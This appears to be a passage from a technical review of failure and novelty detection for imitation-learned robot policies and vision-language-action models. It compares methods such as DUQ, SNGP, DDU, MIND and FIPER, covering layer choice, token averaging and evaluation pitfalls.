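W_c is a learned matrix, n is the length of the centre vector and σ sets the scale. The classifier chooses the class with the highest K_c. If even that value is low, the input is far from every centre and probably unfamiliar.

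To keep the encoder sensitive, training adds a gradient penalty:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how strongly the sum of all the K_c responds to small changes in the input. The penalty discourages responses that are too weak or too strong. In a two-dimensional test, DUQ remained confident far from its training data when the penalty applied only to responses that were too strong.

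With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the penalty raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. It also lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and lengthened each pass over the training data from 27 to 103 seconds. For a model trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits, a weak penalty raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 0.932.

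The penalty doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps every detail. In the mug example, a gradient of 1 for position and 0 for colour has a length of 1, so the penalty is zero even though the encoder has discarded the colour. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say their explanation of why the penalty helps is speculative.

DUQ is also hard to train on larger problems. It failed on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Postels and colleagues blame unstable class centres. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) instead blames the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalization.

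### SNGP: limiting each layer

Spectral normalization relies on residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x). If a change in x changes g(x) by at most α times as much, with α below 1, g(x) can't cancel the change in the sum. With α = 0.5, two inputs 1 apart are between 0.5 and 1.5 apart after the addition. To enforce this limit, spectral normalization estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a chosen maximum.

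These bounds multiply from block to block. After ten blocks with α = 0.5, they are 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. The formal guarantee therefore allows almost complete collapse in a deep network.

Liu and colleagues' SNGP combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output layer. The variance of a Gaussian process depends on the distance from the training data, whereas an ordinary classifier's confidence depends on the distance from the boundary between classes and can be high even far from all the training data. With a single noise-free training point at an embedding distance of d, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the point, 0.63 at d = 1 and almost 1 at d = 3.

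The table shows how each part contributes when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set. The two middle columns give the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting each unfamiliar set.

| Model | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 ms |
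| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 ms |
| Ensemble of ten classifiers | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 ms |

Classification accuracy barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.9%. The extra computing time is also modest compared with an ensemble.

Another drawback comes from approximating the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features to make it fast. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, fitted SNGP to a curve with a gap in the data. With 1,000 training points, its predicted uncertainty was high in the gap, but with a million it was nearly as low there as elsewhere. Their own method, DUE, keeps the constrained encoder but uses a different approximation that avoids this problem.

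### DDU: a Gaussian on constrained features

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether these special output layers are necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian per class to its features and uses the density as the score. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.937 for DUQ.

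DDU is probably the easiest of these methods to adapt to a robot policy, because it doesn't change the output layer. Without classes, an engineer could fit a single Gaussian or an ordinary mixture instead of one Gaussian per class. DUQ's loss requires classes, so it doesn't extend directly to continuous outputs. Both methods are still used for classification, and the software library *probly* (2026) includes them.

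### Does the constraint itself help?

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU's density score with and without spectral normalization on two networks. Wide-ResNet has residual connections, and VGG-16, an older network, does not. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. Tiny ImageNet is another collection of small photographs.

| Network | Spectral normalization | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
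|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Wide-ResNet | yes | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| VGG-16 | no | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| VGG-16 | yes | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 |

The choice of network matters far more than spectral normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections may be responsible, though the two networks also differ in other ways. A comparison in the DUE paper likewise doesn't isolate the effect of constraining the encoder. Another Gaussian-process method improved from 0.498, no better than guessing, to 0.959 with a constrained encoder, but van Amersfoort and colleagues had also changed the network from a VGG to a Wide-ResNet.

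Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in the theory in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* They proved that no function from a higher to a lower dimension can satisfy the two-sided condition, and practical image encoders reduce the dimension. A 96-by-96-pixel colour image has 27,648 numbers. If an encoder reduces these to 64, the image can change slightly in at least 27,584 independent directions without changing the embedding, to a first approximation. Most of these changes would look like noise and never occur in real images, so the encoder could still keep the differences that matter, but the theory doesn't ensure that it will.

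Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for the good results. Under certain conditions, residual blocks with spectral normalization preserve differences between blurred versions of two images, and these coarse differences also survive when the network reduces the resolution. If this carries over to robots, a constrained encoder should register a displaced mug more reliably than a thin crack or shiny glaze.

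Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) provide the most direct evidence of the constraint's drawbacks in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. They found that the constraint reduces collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. It improved detection on simple image sets but made no significant difference on harder ones. It also made classifiers worse at handling harmless changes. When they trained a network on plain handwritten digits and tested it on coloured ones, forcing it to represent colour lowered its accuracy because, in a reversal of the mug example, it reacted to a colour it should have ignored.

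Some evidence still supports the constraint. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network whose two Lipschitz constants an engineer can set directly. Adding it to DUQ improved accuracy on clothing images and detection of digits and letters. The images are small and simple, so the result is compatible with Charpentier and colleagues' findings.

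Even when the constraint helps detect novelty, it may not help predict errors. Postels and colleagues used simulated street scenes with changing rain and daylight to test whether uncertainty was higher where a model was wrong. DDU's density, which doesn't take the model's prediction into account, had an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. The entropy of an ordinary classifier's output reached 0.854.

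### What robot policies keep

Behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning, does not reward a policy for keeping a detail that never affects the demonstrated actions. Whether training removes the detail depends on whether it varied in the demonstrations. Suppose the correct action is a = p, and the policy computes w₁p + w₂c, where c represents the mug's colour and is 0 for red. If the demonstrations include mugs of many colours, any non-zero w₂ causes errors, so training pushes w₂ to zero and colour no longer affects the output. If every mug is red, the colour term is always zero, so the loss has no effect on w₂. The weight might then stay at its initial value, say 0.4, and a blue mug with c = 5 would shift the action by 2.

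Varied demonstrations should therefore make both the policy and its detector less sensitive to irrelevant details. With uniform demonstrations, the response to a new colour depends largely on the initial weights, including any from pretraining.

A policy can also learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the demonstrated action without being the reason for it. If the demonstrators always lift the arm as soon as the gripper closes, a closed gripper predicts the lift perfectly. Training then does little to make the encoder represent whether the mug is in the gripper, which is the information a failure detector needs.

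Feature collapse may explain why the learned scores of Xu and colleagues sometimes depended more on the gripper than on the image features. They don't measure how often this happened, and it doesn't prove feature collapse, since the image features may have contained the evidence but had little effect on the score. Changing a single object in otherwise identical images would help separate the two explanations. If the image features stayed the same, the encoder would have discarded the difference. If they changed but the score didn't, the problem would be in how the score is computed from them.

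Xu and colleagues' spill-wiping task suggests that some policies' embeddings do encode colour. The training data contained only white and grey towels, and the robot usually failed when given a green one. If the encoder had discarded colour, success should not have dropped unless the green cloth also handled differently. High scores on successful attempts with unfamiliar towels are weaker evidence, because the researchers noticed that those attempts were often slow or jerky, which could have raised the scores.

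No one appears to have published a test of whether a distance-aware encoder improves failure detection in an imitation-learned policy or a VLA. Xu and colleagues adapted NatPN, one of the two methods that Charpentier and colleagues studied, but applied it to embeddings from an ordinary encoder. In *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) used imitation learning to train policies for simulated walking robots that respond smoothly to small changes in their observations. This made the policies more robust to noise, but it addresses only the smoothness side of the condition, and the researchers did not test failure detection.

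A VLA's transformer already has residual connections, and spectral normalization can be applied beyond image networks. On BERT, a language model, SNGP raised the AUROC for recognising requests outside a chatbot's services from 0.897 to 0.969. A fair test on a robot would train the same policy with and without spectral normalization, then compare both alarms and task success, because an encoder that preserves every change in lighting or background could make the policy fail more often.

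## Which layer and which feature extractor to read

An engineer can give a detector more detail by retraining the encoder, or by having the detector read a different network or a different part of the same one. With a VLA, the engineer has to choose an encoder, a part of the model, a layer, the token positions, a denoising step and a way to combine the resulting vectors. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but others are supported by little more than a plausible argument.

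### The policy's encoder or a separate one

A separate encoder is a network trained for another purpose. CLIP learned to match photographs with captions, and ResNet classifiers to name the object in a photograph. ReAP and the surgical detector FoMo-FD use another such encoder, DINOv2. Because these networks were not trained on the robot's task, they may keep visual details that the policy has discarded, such as the glaze on a mug or the pattern of a tablecloth. Their image features don't include the instruction or joint readings unless the detector adds them.

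The policy's own encoder needs no extra computation and has already dropped some irrelevant detail. That may be why Römer and colleagues found that random network distillation worked better on embeddings than on raw images. But ReAP's detector for the current view, which uses an outside encoder, beat every detector from other work in time-weighted accuracy with OpenVLA and nearly matched the best of them with π₀. ReAP also trains on a different target, so these results don't isolate the encoder's effect. A controlled test would compute the same score on the same rollouts and change only the encoder.

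A separate model can also detect failures that the policy's signals miss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which detects erratic motion by checking the consistency of the policy's actions and detects a lack of progress with a vision-language model.

Policy updates are another reason to consider a separate encoder. A frozen encoder gives the same vector for the same image after the policy changes, so the old reference data remains usable. But the updated policy may fail in new ways, so the detector still needs testing on new rollouts.

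### Image encoder, backbone or action expert

The image encoder in a VLA such as π₀ does not receive the instruction. If a scene contains a mug and a bowl, the encoder produces the same vectors whichever object the robot should pick up. To detect a mismatch between scene and instruction, a detector therefore needs to read embeddings from the backbone or the action expert.

How the vision-language model connects to the action expert affects what a detector can miss. According to *VLA-FAIL*, X-VLA's action expert receives only the vision-language model's final features, while π₀.₅'s action expert connects to the vision-language model at every layer. All the visual information that influences an action in X-VLA therefore passes through one set of vectors. In π₀.₅, a detail could reach the action expert from an early layer but be missing from the later layer that the detector reads.

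Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, compared the two main parts of π₀.₅ directly. Their detector, MIND, starts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For OpenVLA, it turns 4,096 numbers into a code of 16,384, of which only about fifty are non-zero at a time. Training minimises

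‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ αᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction and αᵢ is the strength of direction i, so a larger λ leaves fewer directions active. MIND names a direction after a recorded fact, such as "bowl grasped", if the fact is true at least 90% of the times the direction is active. A classifier trained on successes and failures then turns the activity of the named directions into a failure score.

The simulated test, which shifted and rotated objects to make π₀.₅ fail more often, had 77 failures and 88 successes. The last two columns give results for a real robot that puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, or stacks cups.

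| Part of π₀.₅ | AUROC, simulated | Failures caught | False alarms | AUROC, stove | AUROC, cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.991 | 99% | 3% | – | – |
| Action expert | 0.985 | 84% | not reported | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Backbone | 0.976 | not reported | 1% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The simulated comparison doesn't settle whether the backbone or the action expert is better. The backbone version used only the current activity of each direction, without the running averages over time that MIND normally adds. For OpenVLA, leaving out these averages and a related measure lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13, so the backbone might have matched the action expert if both had used the same measures. Ahmed and colleagues also don't give the figures needed to compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. The backbone did better on the real robot, but with 19 and 22 attempts the uncertainty is large.

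Reading both parts is a reasonable default if memory and the number of failed rollouts allow it. The combined version detected 99% of the simulated failures, compared with 84% for the action expert alone, even though their AUROCs differ by only 0.006.

The backbone and the action expert differ less in what they represent than you might expect from their names. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called linear probes, to read facts about the scene and the coming action. A probe on the backbone's vector at the last word of the instruction predicted the next action with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, before the action expert had run.

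High scores for such probes need to be compared with scores on an untrained model, though. In an untrained copy of π₀.₅, a probe on the backbone still read the facts of the stove task with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.998 in the trained model. The untrained backbone receives the image and the joint readings, and a probe can use these directly. On the untrained action expert, the probe scored 0.51, which is about chance.

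Other policies may distribute information differently. In LingBot-VLA, another VLA with a separate action expert, a linear probe on the backbone recovered only 7 of 21 facts, so Ahmed and colleagues used only the action expert.

### Early, middle or late layers

Depth made almost no difference to how well linear probes performed on layers 7, 11 and 15 of π₀.₅, although early layers are closer to the image and late layers are closer to the output. Ahmed and colleagues probed these layers on the real robot and found median AUROCs between 0.988 and 0.999 in both parts of the model and on both tasks.

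But being able to read facts such as "lid grasped" from a layer doesn't guarantee a good failure detector. The robot detectors in the table above performed poorly even though they used layer 11, where the probes were nearly perfect. Their poor results probably have more to do with the recordings than with the layer. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in failed attempts show the failure. Probe accuracy on such facts is therefore a poor substitute for testing failure detection when comparing layers.

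The next table lists the layers that recent detectors read and the evidence behind each choice.

| Source | Layer | Evidence for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | last layer, in OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST | no other depth compared |
| *VLA-FAIL* | last layer of the action expert | argument from image classifiers |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | backbone layer 18 in π₀.₅, 16 in GR00T-N1.7 | stated without a comparison |
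| Ahmed and colleagues | layer 22 of 36 in LingBot-VLA's action expert | named more facts than layers 12 and 30 |

Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the choice systematically, and plan to add more layers to their dataset to find out which carry the most general signs of failure. Hide-and-Seek, the probe of Park and colleagues, instead reads the part of the VLA that produces actions. Because the two studies also differ in their labels, data and measures of success, their results are weak evidence of which features are better.

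The choice also affects comparisons between detectors. Podolinsky and colleagues gave every embedding-based detector the same backbone vector, which is a fair way to compare scores and labels. However, this meant that the probes from *SAFE* read averaged backbone vectors instead of the last-layer features used in *SAFE*, so the comparison doesn't test the complete *SAFE* method.

### Normalization and a shared offset

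Even at one depth, a vector can have two versions. For π₀-FAST, *SAFE* tried the features before and after the final normalization layer, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square size and rescales the entries. This removes most differences in length. A distance score will do better before normalization if unusual inputs mainly change the length, and probably better afterwards if length varies for unrelated reasons.

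Ahmed and colleagues found a different problem in π₀.₅ on the real robot. All the vectors shared an offset that made up 88 to 95% of their length. Mahalanobis distance removes this offset by subtracting the mean, but cosine distance is normally computed without that step.

In the earlier example, the cosine distance was 0 between (1, 0) and (3, 0) and 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a third entry of 10 to every vector changes these distances to 0.018 and 0.010, so the first pair is now farther apart than the second. When vectors share a large offset, cosine distance ranks them much as Euclidean distance does.

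This might explain why, on unseen tasks in *SAFE*, nearest-neighbour scores with Euclidean and cosine distance had nearly the same AUROC for π₀-FAST (0.841 and 0.846) and π₀ (0.707 and 0.703), but not for OpenVLA (0.552 and 0.695). π₀-FAST and π₀ may have an offset similar to that of their successor, π₀.₅, but *SAFE* doesn't report measuring it.

### Token positions

Different tokens carry different information at the same layer. Image-patch tokens describe parts of the scene, instruction tokens describe the task in context, and action tokens describe the upcoming motion. When a VLA generates action tokens one by one, the vector used to predict the first token depends only on the observation and the instruction, while the vector used to predict the last can also depend on the action tokens already generated.

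Position in the action chunk can matter even when every position shares the same output layer. *VLA-FAIL* tested this by computing its Mahalanobis distance both with a separate mean and covariance for each position and with one shared mean and covariance. It compared the two by detection time accumulated over the range of achievable alarm precision, where lower is better. A missed failure counts as a detection time of 1.

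| Task | X-VLA, one set | X-VLA, per position | π₀.₅, one set | π₀.₅, per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Drawer | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Blocks | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Cups | 0.42 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Stacking T-shaped blocks | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Mixer | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The table omits π₀.₅ on the cups task because the published figure for separate statistics, 0.28, conflicts with the 0.52 in the paper's main results. Separate statistics are better in all 11 remaining comparisons, although the uncertainty is large for π₀.₅ in the kitchen. Figures from different tasks aren't comparable, because the highest possible value for each task is one minus its failure rate.

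The likely reason is the same as for demonstrations that form several clusters. If a feature is normally near 0 at the first position and near 10 at the last, a single Gaussian fitted to both positions gives 5 a high density, even though 5 is abnormal at either one.

*VLA-FAIL* adds that the last-layer features still contain information from earlier layers that the output layer ignores. This information can vary from position to position without changing the action. A covariance fitted to all positions treats that variation as normal at every position.

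### Averaging over tokens

Keeping every token separate takes a lot of computation, so most probes combine them. Podolinsky and colleagues use separate averages, which keep the wrist camera's view apart from the scene camera's. This can matter a lot, since FoMo-FD detected about twice as many failures from the wrist camera as from the fixed one in its surgical tests.

Averaging patch embeddings makes it easier to detect small changes across the whole image but harder to detect a large change in one spot. Suppose an image has 256 patches, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging reduces the noise to 1/16. If an object slips and four patches each change by 4, the average changes by 4 × 4/256 = 1/16, which is only one standard deviation, while each affected patch changes by four. The average becomes more sensitive than a single patch once more than 16 patches change by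 that amount. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the exact number will differ, but a slipping screw is harder to detect from an averaged embedding than a falling pot because it changes fewer patches.

A few very long vectors can also distort the average. Ahmed and colleagues excluded two tokens from each frame because the policy attends to them in every image and their vectors are far longer than the others. An average that includes such tokens may change little when the scene changes.

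Averaging vectors over tokens may remove useful structure, though the evidence is indirect. In an earlier study, Swann and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to vectors averaged over all tokens. They classed at most one in ten directions as general, and the others were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues fitted theirs to individual token vectors and found many directions that kept their meaning in new episodes. But they also changed the rule for naming directions, so averaging may not account for the whole difference.

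*SAFE* comes closest to systematically testing how to combine tokens. It chose between the first, last, averaged and joined vectors, and for π₀ it made this choice separately for the positions in the action chunk and for the denoising steps. It doesn't report a score for each option, so it doesn't show how much the choice matters or whether one option is generally best. For the real robot, *SAFE* used the average of the normalized vectors, which it had chosen in advance.

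### Denoising steps

With a diffusion or flow-matching action expert, the designer must also choose which denoising step to read features from. *VLA-FAIL* reads them at the first step, using the same noise chunk for every observation. By the last step, the action expert's input is almost the finished action chunk, and Ahmed and colleagues found that 57 to 59% of the variance in π₀.₅'s features at that point reflects the action being generated. A score from the last step therefore partly measures whether the action is unusual, and could raise a false alarm on a rare but correct movement.

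Reading the first step avoids this copying, apparently without losing the relevant information. On the stove task, linear probes read facts about the scene and the coming action with a median AUROC of at least 0.997 at both steps. But the information seems to be arranged differently at each step. Using their rule, Ahmed and colleagues could name none of the sparse autoencoder's directions at the first step, but at the last step they could name five for the stove and 14 for the cups. This difference may affect a trained probe less than a method that relies on individual directions.

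Fixing the noise means choosing a noise chunk, and some chunks may work better than others. Over three random seeds for π₀.₅ on the kitchen task, the area under the precision-recall curve of *VLA-FAIL*'s distance averaged 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82. On the blocks task, the interval was only 0.72 to 0.74. Averaging the distances from several fixed chunks could reduce this variation, but each additional chunk would need another pass through the action expert.

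### Combining steps over time

The last choice is how much history the detector combines. MIND adds running averages over 4, 16 and 64 frames, which show how long each named direction has been active, and a switching rate, which is high when a direction keeps turning on and off. If a robot keeps missing a grasp, "gripper closing" might be active in every other frame for 16 frames. Any single frame could come from a normal grasp, but the high switching rate shows the repetition.

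Removing these measures lowered MIND's AUROC for OpenVLA from 0.89 to 0.81 on LIBERO's Object tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on its Goal tasks. These drops are larger than the differences between the two parts of π₀.₅ in simulation. The policies and tasks differ, but an engineer's choice of measures may matter more than the choice of layer.

### Equal AUROC, different alarms

AUROC can fail to show a difference between layers that matters in practice. In this invented example, two layers each produce scores for 10 failed and 20 successful rollouts, and the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, or one false alarm among the 20 successes.

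| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures scoring above all 20 successes | 8 | 0 |
| Failures scoring above exactly 16 successes | 0 | 10 |
| Failures scoring below all 20 successes | 2 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 80% | 0% |
| Detection rate at 20% false alarms | 80% | 100% |

With both layers, the failure scores higher than the success in 160 of the 200 pairs. With layer B, however, four successes score higher than every failure, so no threshold can catch a failure without raising at least four false alarms. Layer A is clearly better at a 5% false-alarm rate, and layer B at 20%. A comparison of layers should therefore use the false-alarm rate the robot will operate at.

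### Choosing a layer without reusing the test rollouts

Trying many layers on the test rollouts and reporting the best one inflates the result, even if every layer is equally good. Suppose 18 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70. With 50 failures and 50 successes, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors were independent, the best layer would have a measured AUROC of about 0.79 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar features, so their errors are correlated and the real inflation is smaller. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the best measured AUROC would still average about 0.75.

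*SAFE* chose its feature combination, learning rate and weight penalty together, from 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 135 combinations for the π₀ probes on LIBERO-10. It compared them on the held-out rollouts of the seen tasks, about 140 per split, of which about 21 would be failures at π₀'s overall failure rate. The published results for seen tasks come from the same rollouts, so they are probably somewhat too high. The AUROCs for unseen tasks don't have this problem, because *SAFE* didn't use those tasks for selection.

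*SAFE* also used the successes among these rollouts to set the alarm threshold. This weakens the conformal guarantee, because the selection may favour settings that happen to give these successes low scores. New successes would then score above the threshold more often than intended.

Small robot datasets make the problem worse. For the stove and cups tasks, Ahmed and colleagues specified several versions of MIND in advance and highlighted the best for each. On the stove task, averaging three kinds of classifier raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.84. On the cups task, using a separate classifier for each group of tokens raised it from 0.60 to 0.70. Fixing the list in advance limited the number of attempts, but they still used the same rollouts to choose the best version and to score it. The best version also differed between the two tasks, which is another reason to doubt that the gains would carry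 over to a third.

Podolinsky and colleagues keep these roles apart. They use 65% of the rollouts from seen tasks for training, 15% for choosing settings, 10% for the threshold and 10% for testing, and never use unseen tasks for any choice. A similar procedure would work for layers:

1. Record the averaged vectors of every candidate layer during the same rollouts. For 18 layers with 2,048 numbers each, this takes about 147 kB per policy call.
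2. Set aside some tasks for the final test, and some successful rollouts from the other tasks for the threshold.
3. Hold out each of the remaining tasks in turn, fit the score on the others for every layer, and measure the detection rate on the held-out task at the intended false-alarm rate.
4. Choose the layer with the best average, refit the score, set the threshold and run the final test once.

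Holding out whole tasks in the third step matters if the robot will face new tasks, because a layer may perform best on new rollouts of familiar tasks due to details specific to those tasks.

An engineer building a success-only detector can't tell from successes alone which layer separates them from failures. Comparing layers by AUROC uses failed rollouts, even if the final score and threshold are computed only from successes. The engineer can instead fix the layer in advance, or choose it using failures from another robot or a simulator, assuming the same layer will work on the new robot.

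## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a failing robot

A detector fitted only to successful runs measures how far the robot's current embedding is from the embeddings in those runs, whichever layer they come from. This distance is a useful warning only if large values coincide with failure, and often they don't. For example, a robot can complete its task in a scene it has never seen, or drop a mug in one it has seen many times.

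Suppose a robot attempts 100 episodes, 70 in familiar conditions and 30 in unfamiliar ones.

| Conditions | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the 30 unfamiliar episodes. It catches 10 of the 17 failures (59%) and raises 20 false alarms among the 83 successes (24%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. A better encoder or density model can't improve these figures, because the detector already separates familiar from unfamiliar episodes without error.

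Improving the policy can make a detector that flags every unfamiliar episode less accurate. If retraining lets the robot succeed in 28 of the 30 unfamiliar episodes, the detector catches 2 of 9 failures and wrongly flags 28 of 91 successes. Its balanced accuracy falls to 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because unfamiliar episodes now fail less often than familiar ones.

### What a model can handle

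Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made this argument about image classifiers. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A monitor should reject any input outside this set, which is the model's scope. The scope depends on the model's weights, whereas the usual definition of "in-distribution" depends only on the training data.

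That definition is also vague, because there is no obvious point at which a gradually altered image becomes unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every image brightened by a factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for every error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to vision-based landing, treats novelty as a rough proxy for error at best.

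Guérin and colleagues found that monitors work better when engineers fit them only to examples the model gets right. A monitor fitted to a robot policy's own successful rollouts already meets this condition, but one fitted to human demonstrations doesn't, because a demonstrated situation counts as familiar even if the policy never learned to handle it.

Unlike a classifier, a robot receives a long series of inputs in each episode. If a mug slips in a familiar scene, the next images show it on the floor and may be unfamiliar. A score computed at every step can therefore detect failures that begin in familiar conditions, though often only after they have begun.

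### FIPER's two scores

Römer and colleagues designed FIPER to separate failure from mere novelty. It combines RND-OE, the random network distillation score on the policy's embeddings, with action-chunk entropy. To compute the entropy, the software samples between 30 and 256 action chunks for the current observation, depending on the task. For each future step in the chunk, it sorts the predicted hand positions into bins and computes

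E = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of samples in bin c. The score is the sum of E over the chunk. For one future step, 32 samples in a single bin give 0 bits, an even split between two bins gives 1 bit, and an even spread over eight bins gives 3 bits. The distance between the bins doesn't matter, so two tight clusters score low however far apart they are.

FIPER raises an alarm only when its embedding score and its action entropy, each summed over its window, exceed their thresholds at the same step. If the policy can handle an unfamiliar scene, its sampled actions should stay close together, which keeps the entropy too low for an alarm. There should also be no alarm when the sampled actions briefly vary widely in a familiar scene, because the embedding score should stay low.

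Römer and colleagues tested the detectors on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They fitted the detectors to 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and ten per real task, then changed the conditions to provoke failures. The counts below are calculated from their published success rates.

| Task | What changed | Familiar: succeeded / failed | Changed: succeeded / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
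| Sorting blocks into boxes | block sizes, box positions | 89 / 11 | 171 / 129 |
| Stacking blocks | block sizes, target location | 120 / 80 | 216 / 384 |
| PushT | shape and size of the T | 60 / 90 | about 44 / 106 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | position and twist of the rope | none | 10 / 10 |
| Pushing a chair under a table | starting position of the chair | none | about 13 / 7 |

From these counts we can calculate how well a detector would do if it flagged every run under changed conditions and no others. In the sorting task, it would flag 92% of failures and leave 34% of successes unflagged. RND-OE also flagged 92% of failures but left only 26% of successes unflagged, so it did no better than a detector of change. In PushT, RND-OE's balanced accuracy was 0.55, against 0.56 for the detector of change. RND-OE did better in the stacking task, with 0.70 against 0.59.

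On the real tasks, every test rollout had changed conditions, so a detector that only detected change would flag all of them and have a balanced accuracy of 0.50. PCA with k-means did this on the chair task. RND-OE reached 0.72 on the rope task and 0.80 on the chair task, so it must have picked up differences between rollouts that were all unfamiliar.

### FIPER's results

Römer and colleagues also compared average scores in the four cases. The most informative comparison is between successes in changed conditions and failures in familiar ones, because a score that measured only novelty would wrongly be higher for the successes. Both RND-OE and action-chunk entropy were clearly higher for the failures. RND-OE separated the two groups more than PCA with k-means or logpZO did, and action-chunk entropy separated them more than the other action scores did. This comparison is possible only for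 the simulated tasks, because the real ones have no test rollouts in familiar conditions.

A gap between averages doesn't guarantee a good alarm, as the detection results show. The table gives averages over all five tasks.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate | True negative rate | Detection time | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA with k-means | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
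| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| RND-A | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| RND-OE | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| FIPER (both must agree) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

PCA with k-means flagged three quarters of the successes. Some of these false alarms come from its threshold, a separate quantile at each step, which is the most sensitive of the three rules. But action-chunk entropy and FIPER use the same rule and raised far fewer.

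FIPER has the highest average but doesn't win every task. logpZO was slightly more accurate at sorting (0.67 against 0.66), and PCA with k-means was more accurate at stacking (0.75 against 0.73). The benefit of adding the embedding score to action-chunk entropy is also very uneven:

| Task | Action-chunk entropy alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.71 | 0.71 |
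| Pretzel | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Four fifths of the average gain comes from the chair task, which has 20 test rollouts. On the three simulated tasks, which have 1,500 test rollouts in total, the combination adds almost nothing. The idea behind FIPER may still be right, but these results are weak evidence that the embedding score helps distinguish failure from novelty. They also don't correct for failed attempts being longer.

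### Requiring both scores or either one

Suppose two scores each flag 40% of successes and 90% of failures, independently of each other. An alarm that goes off only when both scores flag a run (AND) flags 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of successes and 81% of failures. An alarm that goes off when either score does (OR) flags 64% of successes and 99% of failures. Real scores aren't independent. AND works best when the two scores react to the same failures but to different harmless events.

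With a separate quantile at each step, OR caught every failure but left only 5% of successes undisturbed, while AND caught 91% of failures and left 65% of successes undisturbed. OR did better with a constant threshold, catching 93% of failures and leaving 43% of successes undisturbed. Römer and colleagues recommend this stricter threshold for anyone who uses OR.

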